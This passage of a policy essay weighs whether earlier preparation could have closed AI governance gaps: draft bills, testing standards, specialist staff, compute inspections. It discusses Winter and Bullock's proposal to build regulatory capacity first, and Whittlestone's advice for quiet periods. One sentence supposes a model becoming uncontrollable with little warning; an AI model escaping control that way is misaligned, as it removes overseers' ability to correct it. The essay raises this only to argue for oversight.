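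The third dispute is whether more preparation would have taken people away from necessary technical work. Preparing a bill need not have done so, since lawyers and former officials would have made up the team. One participant in the thread asked sarcastically whether the field should have told computer scientists with no talent for talking to people to write a media plan. That is a good argument against reassigning those scientists, but not against hiring other people.

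Tests and standards are different, because only people who understood the models could have designed them, and such people were scarce. How much the field would have lost by moving some of them to this work depends on what they were already doing. Ngo argues in his retrospective that much of what companies called alignment research ended up making AI more capable. Several researchers with safety motives worked on WebGPT, a system that let a language model search the web, partly because they hoped it would make models more honest. According to Ngo, WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. If he is right, some safety researchers helped build a product that the field was unprepared for.

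Christiano disputes that training on human feedback, a method he helped develop, mattered much to ChatGPT's success. Ngo responds that in an earlier OpenAI study, people preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to that of a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. This is good evidence that the method made models more pleasant to use, but weaker evidence about what these researchers would have achieved if they had spent 2021 designing tests for governments.

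### Labour, science and willing governments

The gaps differ in what it would have taken to close them.

| Missing in early 2023 | Main obstacle | What an earlier start could have produced |
|---|---|---|
| Bill text on incident reports, whistleblowers and auditors' access | Labour | A complete draft that lawyers had already criticised |
| A standard for reporting how testers examined a model | Labour | A checklist, though not yet a formal standard |
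| Specialists on Congress, China and standards committees | Labour and money, over several years | More people whom officials already knew |
| A test score that counts as dangerous | Science, then a political decision | A provisional figure, likely to be wrong |
| A reliable audit of a model's internals | Science | Access for auditors, but no dependable method |
| Inspections that could catch a secret training run | Science and engineering | Some of the research that still remains to be done |
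| An international inspectorate or a global compute cap | Governments' willingness | A better treaty text with nobody ready to sign it |

Money spent early enough could have bought most of what is in the top three rows. A law firm can draft a clause in a month, but an analyst needs years to earn the trust of a subcommittee's staff. The shortage of specialists was therefore probably more harmful than the shortage of text, and harder to repair once Schumer had asked for help.

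The scientific gaps are less clear-cut than they look in the table, because research goes faster when more people do it. Shavit's inspection scheme, for example, was largely the work of one person. A team that began in 2020 could have reached the same point sooner and then built a prototype. But more researchers would not have guaranteed a reliable way to audit a model's internals, which the field still lacks after three more years and much more money.

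Preparation could not have closed the last gap, though earlier research on inspections might have removed one excuse for refusing them.

### Building capacity before writing rules

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose a way to prepare without knowing what future models will be like. They assume that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, could realistically arrive within about ten years. They expect companies to neglect risks that fall on everyone else if governments leave AI to the market, but warn that strict rules now may drive developers abroad and regulate the wrong things. They therefore want governments to build up the ability to regulate and to use it if the need becomes clear.

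Winter and Bullock would start with reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers and secure channels for sharing information with allies. Officials could update legal definitions without a new statute. Governments would also test models before release and publish voluntary standards for protecting model weights from theft. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible, with taxpayers bearing most of the cost. Institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits for certainty may start too late.

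This is a good answer to the worry about stale plans, because an office of people who know how to test models can move on to the next model when a threshold based on GPT-4 goes out of date. Britain's experience supports the argument only in part, because Hogarth's taskforce hired researchers within months. But the field had already trained some of them, and access to unreleased models took longer.

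The claim about negligible burdens is less convincing. Mandatory testing can delay a release. Flexible powers can also leave companies unsure what to expect, as the Trump administration's unpublished framework for reviewing models did, so a government that wants the benefits of discretion has to publish how it will use it.

Winter and Bullock's plan also works best if evidence of danger arrives before the danger. If a model could become uncontrollable with little warning, a well-staffed office that had not yet imposed any rules might act too late. People who expect such a sudden change would want some binding rules in place beforehand, even imperfect ones.

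Officials' interest can also fade before the new office has proved useful. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone, who advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, contrasted the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 with its successor in Paris in early 2025, where Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. She recommended using such quiet periods to write blueprints for laws that could not yet pass. She thought a striking new capability or a serious incident might revive interest, and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 helped to do so.
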